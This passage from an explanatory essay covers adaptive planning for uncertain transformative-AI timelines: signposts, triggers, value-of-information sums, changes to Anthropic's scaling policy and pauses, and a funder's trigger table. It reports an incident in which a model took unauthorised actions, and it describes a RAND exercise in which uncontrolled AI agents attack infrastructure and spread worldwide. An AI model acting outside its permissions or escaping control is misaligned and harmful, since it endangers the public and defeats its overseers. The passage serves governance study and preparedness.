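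Titotal's advice is therefore right where half the effort achieves more than half the results, which planners could check by comparing small programmes with large ones. Where a project achieves little until it reaches a certain size, or a person has only one career, a compromise can be worse than either extreme. Ord says in the interview with Wiblin that individuals should specialise while the community covers every plausible date. He also thinks people give too much weight to the regret they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete. Specialising only works as a hedge if somebody keeps track of who is covering which date, and Ord can't tell how the work is divided now.

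If transformative AI doesn't arrive early, titotal's warning will look justified if the people who planned for early arrival have lost savings, careers or credibility that they can't recover, and overstated if most of them have moved on to other useful work. The critics' charge is easier to test now, by asking anyone who calls a plan robust what they would have done if they had never heard of transformative AI. If they would have chosen exactly the same plan, they should have to show that it would still do well if the technology arrived by 2030.

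## Running experiments, watching for signs and changing course

The funder has settled on Split, but 23% of its budget depends on a guess about how much good early work does. It can change that division before transformative AI arrives. It can decide now which evidence would change its mind, and prepare its next steps.

### Building a plan that can change

Kwakkel, in *Managing deep uncertainty*, describes adaptive planning as designing a plan from the start so that people can alter it as the future unfolds. Such a plan has five parts:

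1. an action to take now;
2. the assumptions that the action rests on;
3. a signpost for each assumption, meaning an observable measure chosen in advance;
4. a trigger, which is the level of the signpost at which the planner switches;
5. an alternative, prepared before anyone needs it.

Assumption-based planning, which RAND developed for the US Army, starts with an existing plan. The planners list its assumptions and keep those that could plausibly fail and would ruin the plan if they did. For each one, they choose warning signs to watch for (called signposts), actions that make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedges in case it fails. For example, the funder's institute assumes that outside researchers will still have access to leading AI systems in 2035. The funder could track how many companies grant such access, pay for agreements that guarantee it, and train some researchers in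 work that doesn't need it.

In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method for planning longer sequences of decisions. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* explains that planners look for each policy's "adaptation tipping point", the condition under which it stops meeting its goals. They then use scenarios to estimate when that condition will arrive. Suppose a dyke is high enough until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres. Engineers can know this limit without knowing when the sea will reach it. The dyke will last 50 years if the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, but only 25 if it rises by 2.

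The planners do the same for every possible replacement and join the policies into pathways, in which each policy takes over when the previous one fails. In one simplified example, the current policy starts missing its targets after four years, and there are four possible replacements. Policies A and D would meet the targets for a century in every climate scenario. Policy B would last only about five years. Policy C would last the century in all but one scenario, where the planners would have to switch again. If C were much cheaper than A, they could reasonably start with C and watch for signs of the bad scenario. Each trigger has to come early enough before the tipping point to leave time to put the next policy in place.

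The Dutch government based its Delta Programme, the national plan for flood protection and fresh water, on this approach. Haasnoot and colleagues demonstrated it on the area around the IJsselmeer, a large freshwater lake. The Thames Estuary 2100 project in England also used it. These plans cover many decades, so it is too early to know whether the authorities will change course when conditions reach a trigger.

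Flood planners also have advantages that AI planners lack. The sea rises slowly compared with the time it takes to build a dyke, and everyone agrees on how to measure it. The method assumes that people largely agree on the goals and on which system they are studying. People who disagree about whether fast automation is a success or a disaster would not agree on a tipping point. Changing the goals or the system partway through can also be expensive.

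### What a sign is worth

A sign is only worth watching for if it could change the decision. The funder can use its scores for the three plans and the average of its models to work out what would change its decision. If the probabilities of the two later periods stay in the same ratio to each other, Long has the highest expected score when the chance of arrival by 2030 is below 35%. Split is best from 35% to 54%, and Quick is best above that. The funder currently puts the chance at 23.3%, so Long is best, with an expected score of 54.2.

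Suppose the funder could learn for certain, before choosing, whether transformative AI will arrive by 2030. It would choose Quick if so and Long if not. Its expected score would be

0.233 × 60 + 0.333 × 55 + 0.433 × 80 = 67.0

Certainty is therefore worth up to 12.8 points, but no real test provides it. Suppose a test flags early arrival 80% of the time when it is coming and 20% of the time when it isn't. The probability of a flag is 0.8 × 23.3% + 0.2 × 76.7%, or 34%. A flag raises the chance of early arrival to 55%, and Quick is then narrowly the best plan, with an expected score of 44.9 against 44.6 for Split and 33.9 for Long. Without a flag, the chance of early arrival falls to 7%, and Long has an expected score of 64.6. The overall expected score is 0.34 × 44.9 + 0.66 × 64.6, or 57.9.

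| What the funder learns before choosing | What it does | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | Long | 54.2 |
| A test with 60% detection and 40% false alarms | Long, whatever the result | 54.2 |
| A test with 80% detection and 20% false alarms | Quick after a flag, otherwise Long | 57.9 |
| Whether arrival is early, for certain | Quick if early, otherwise Long | 67.0 |

The 80% test captures less than a third of the value of certainty. The 60% test is worth nothing, because a flag would raise the chance of early arrival only to 31%, and Long would still be best.

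Losses from switching can erase the gain. If the funder starts on Long and moves to Quick after a flag, it gains an average of 11 points per switch, but it might easily lose that many by cancelling long grants and hiring new staff. The funder could avoid this loss by waiting for the result before starting anything. But if waiting reduced every score by more than about 6%, it would do better to choose Long immediately. If waiting reduced scores by more than 19%, even a perfect test would not be worth waiting for.

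The sign may also come too late. Suppose that by the time the flag appeared, Quick and Split could do only half as much good before an early arrival, scoring 30 and 20 instead of 60 and 40. After a flag, their expected scores would be 28.4 and 33.6, both below Long's, which would still be 33.9, so the funder should ignore the flag.

Nobody can measure how often a test detects the approach of transformative AI, because it has never arrived. The 80% and 20% are invented, and any figures used in a real decision would be guesses. The funder can more easily judge whether the sign is at least 1.8 times as likely to appear if arrival is early as if it isn't. If the ratio is lower than that, seeing the sign can't raise the chance of early arrival above 35%.

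The funder chose Split for its worst-case score of 40, and an imperfect test doesn't improve on that. If the funder followed the 80% test, Long would score 5 after a missed early arrival, and Quick could score 20 after a false alarm. Certain knowledge would raise the worst score to 55, but the funder can't get it. It therefore keeps Split and adjusts only the doubtful 23% of its budget in response to signs.

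### The signs that RAND proposes for AI

Sarma and colleagues suggest five areas for decision-makers to watch, each tied to a question on which forecasters disagree.

| Area | What to watch | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | Tests designed so that memorised answers don't help | Can present methods produce general reasoning? |
| Automation of AI research | Share of research and engineering tasks that AI does; its part in new research directions | Will AI speed up its own development? |
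| Economic usefulness | Productivity, and adoption beyond pilot projects | How long does society take to use a new ability? |
| Investment in computing power | Cost of training runs, and whether larger ones still bring improvement | Are returns to scale diminishing? |
| Abilities relevant to security | Government evaluations in areas such as cyberattack and biology | Can AI carry out attacks, or only describe them? |

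They also give two examples of triggers. Planners should revise the assumptions behind late arrival if AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

Both triggers would be hard to detect. METR's longest tasks take 30 hours, so its current tests could not show when AI had reached the first trigger, two weeks of work (about 80 hours). Only the AI companies can see how much of their research AI is doing, and Sarma and colleagues expect them to hesitate to share the figure for fear of competitors and regulators. Tests also become less useful as AI improves. The suggested remedies are tests with new questions every month, secret test questions, and evaluators who don't work for the companies. If transformative AI might come in the late 2020s, yearly reviews would be too infrequent.

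Different decisions need different signs. Sarma and colleagues think security measures should respond when a dangerous ability first exists, even if no product offers it. Help for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages. But retraining and unemployment insurance programmes take years to legislate and set up. Governments have to build them before those effects appear, because an adaptive plan is not much better than no plan if the measures it would switch to aren't ready.

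The report also warns against treating its indicators as triggers for a fixed response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests meant to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues think this is partly because thresholds are hard to define in advance and people dispute their importance once AI systems reach them.

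That history is weaker evidence against triggers than it seems. No government had promised to act when an AI system passed a bar exam, so governments' inaction doesn't show what they would have done after making such a promise. AI companies provide better evidence because some of them did make promises.

### Triggers in company safety policies

Mengesha describes the triggers that three leading companies use: Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" risk categories, and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. Mengesha says these policies firmly commit the companies to halt or withhold a system that lacks the safeguards required at its level, but this stopped being true of Anthropic in February 2026.

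Anthropic's September 2023 policy originally committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing the company to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons requests. In May 2025, the company activated its third level of safeguards under the policy for the relevant models.

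Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic explained that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It also argued that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and that governments had been slow to act.

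GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic did not lower any safeguards it already had. But some stricter safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic's new safety goals are public targets that it doesn't treat as binding. According to the forum post *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, Anthropic must still delay development under some conditions, until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk or has used up its lead over competitors. With a lead of a few months, the policy could require a delay of a few months at most.

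thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic presents the change as an honest response to a policy that wasn't working. Both can be true. The ambiguity was real, but a planner who relied on the promise in 2023 would have found that the company could rewrite it before the hardest part came due.

Problems with the thresholds continued after the rewrite. One threshold concerned AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers could take this to mean either doubling the progress of AI's abilities or doubling researchers' productivity, so five weeks later version 3.1 specified the former (Anthropic, 2026). In February the company had also judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier threshold for automating AI research, while admitting that this was getting harder to rule out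 and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It still published the kind of risk report that crossing the threshold would have required. Acting as if a disputed threshold has been crossed is a sensible way to deal with ambiguity when the response takes little effort, but it is much harder to do when the response is to stop training.

Uncertain thresholds also make it harder for companies to act together. Mengesha cites experiments in which people pay into a common fund to avoid a shared disaster. When they didn't know how much would be enough, contributions collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate.

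Later in 2026 Anthropic paused some work, though its policy no longer contained the old promise. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which a model took unauthorised actions. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer list of measures. Anthropic would pause the general release of new frontier models, delay training the next one by six weeks, and wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to help with research on its successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the training delay. The company will review its progress in January and extend the delay if it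 isn't satisfied, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*.

So a company can pause without a binding trigger, even under pressure from shareholders. (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading eleven days earlier, rose on the news.) But the company itself chose when to pause, for how long and what test would end the pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the steps voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time. Until then, governments and funders can't plan around them as they could around a fixed trigger.

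One company's promise to stop is also hard to rely on, because its rivals may not stop. In 2023 an open letter asked every AI company to pause the training of its most powerful systems for six months. None did, according to Lawfare, because none could be confident that the others would follow. Amodei now proposes laws that would let regulators block commercial releases and internal training. A law would settle who has the authority to stop a company, but regulators would still have to rely on the same ambiguous tests.

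### Rehearsing a crisis with people

A trigger is useless if the people responsible don't know what to do when it occurs. RAND has studied this in its 52 "Day After" AI crisis exercises. Girven says their aim is preparedness rather than prediction.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. Participants played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. They first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

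The four runs had 50 participants in total. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had a single official among its twelve participants, while another had only officials.

In every run, the participants' choices depended on who they thought was behind the attack. They wanted to prepare for conflict around Taiwan if it was China, but wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly if it was a rogue AI, and they could hardly do both. A signpost can therefore be obvious and still not show which plan to switch to. Participants did find some steps that made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

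Participants also found that they lacked the means to act. They thought the government would struggle to shut down dangerous machines, many of which private companies had built or imported. They wanted the ability to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, backups for essential services, and a private channel to China set up in advance. In the two runs that discussed the public's role, participants disagreed about whether civilians should destroy machines that might be infected.

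The scenario withheld the culprit's identity and then made it matter, so the agreement about attribution is less impressive than it sounds. The exercises also recorded what people wanted but couldn't show whether it would have helped, because no group could trace the attack quickly. Smith and colleagues plan to give some future groups that ability, or a ready-made response plan. Choosing those groups at random would bring the exercise much closer to an experiment.

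Even then, a role-play can't show how people would behave when shutting down a real power grid would kill people, or when admitting a mistake would end a career. It also can't show how likely the crisis is. The participants had been told they were in an AI exercise, while real officials facing a mysterious cyberattack might take weeks to consider that an AI had acted alone.

### Setting triggers that someone will act on

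The funder sets its first trigger by working backwards from the time it needs to prepare. Suppose a programme of fast grants takes a year to set up, and the funder wants it running by the time AI systems have a time horizon of 167 hours, a working month. If the horizon doubles every 4 months, it will double three times during that year, so the funder has to start when the horizon reaches 21 hours. If it doubles every 7 months, the funder can wait until 51 hours. Since it doesn't know which pace is right, it uses 21 hours and accepts that it may start nine months too early.

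At either pace, the horizon would have grown from 12 hours in February 2026 to more than 21 hours by about August. METR's measurements are too uncertain at that level to confirm this, but waiting for confirmation could use up the year. The funder therefore treats the trigger as reached and starts setting up the programme with part of its flexible 23%.

It then sets triggers for three other assumptions. The trigger levels are judgements, except for the 50%, which comes from RAND, and the 43%, which comes from the funder's rule for dividing effort.

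| Assumption | Signpost | Trigger | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|---|
| People still do most AI research | Companies' figures, checked by outside evaluators | AI does more than 50% at any leading company | Make no new ten-year grants until the funder has redone its forecast |
| Computing power keeps growing | Cost of the largest training runs | No growth for two years | Move the flexible 23% to long projects |
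| Other funders neglect early arrival | Yearly survey of their grants | More than 43% of all spending is aimed at early arrival | Aim new money at later periods |

A false alarm that pauses ten-year grants delays some good projects, whereas missing the automation of AI research could make those projects pointless. The funder can therefore accept more false alarms from the trigger for AI research automation than from the one for computing power. But Mengesha warns that repeated false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standard. Mengesha also warns that monitoring dwindles to occasional check-ins unless someone keeps funding it.

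Someone must also have the authority to change course. Mengesha points out that no single body has this authority for AI as a whole, but the funder is one organisation and can decide now who has it. Its board votes that the director will carry out each response within 60 days of a trigger unless the board votes to stop it. The board also appoints an outsider to decide whether the trigger has been reached.

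The board could still change the rule as the threshold approached, as Anthropic did. The funder therefore decides that any change to a trigger will take effect only after a year. This wait would also delay fixes to a badly worded threshold. Anthropic had to clarify one of its own after five weeks, so the outsider may approve clarifications immediately.
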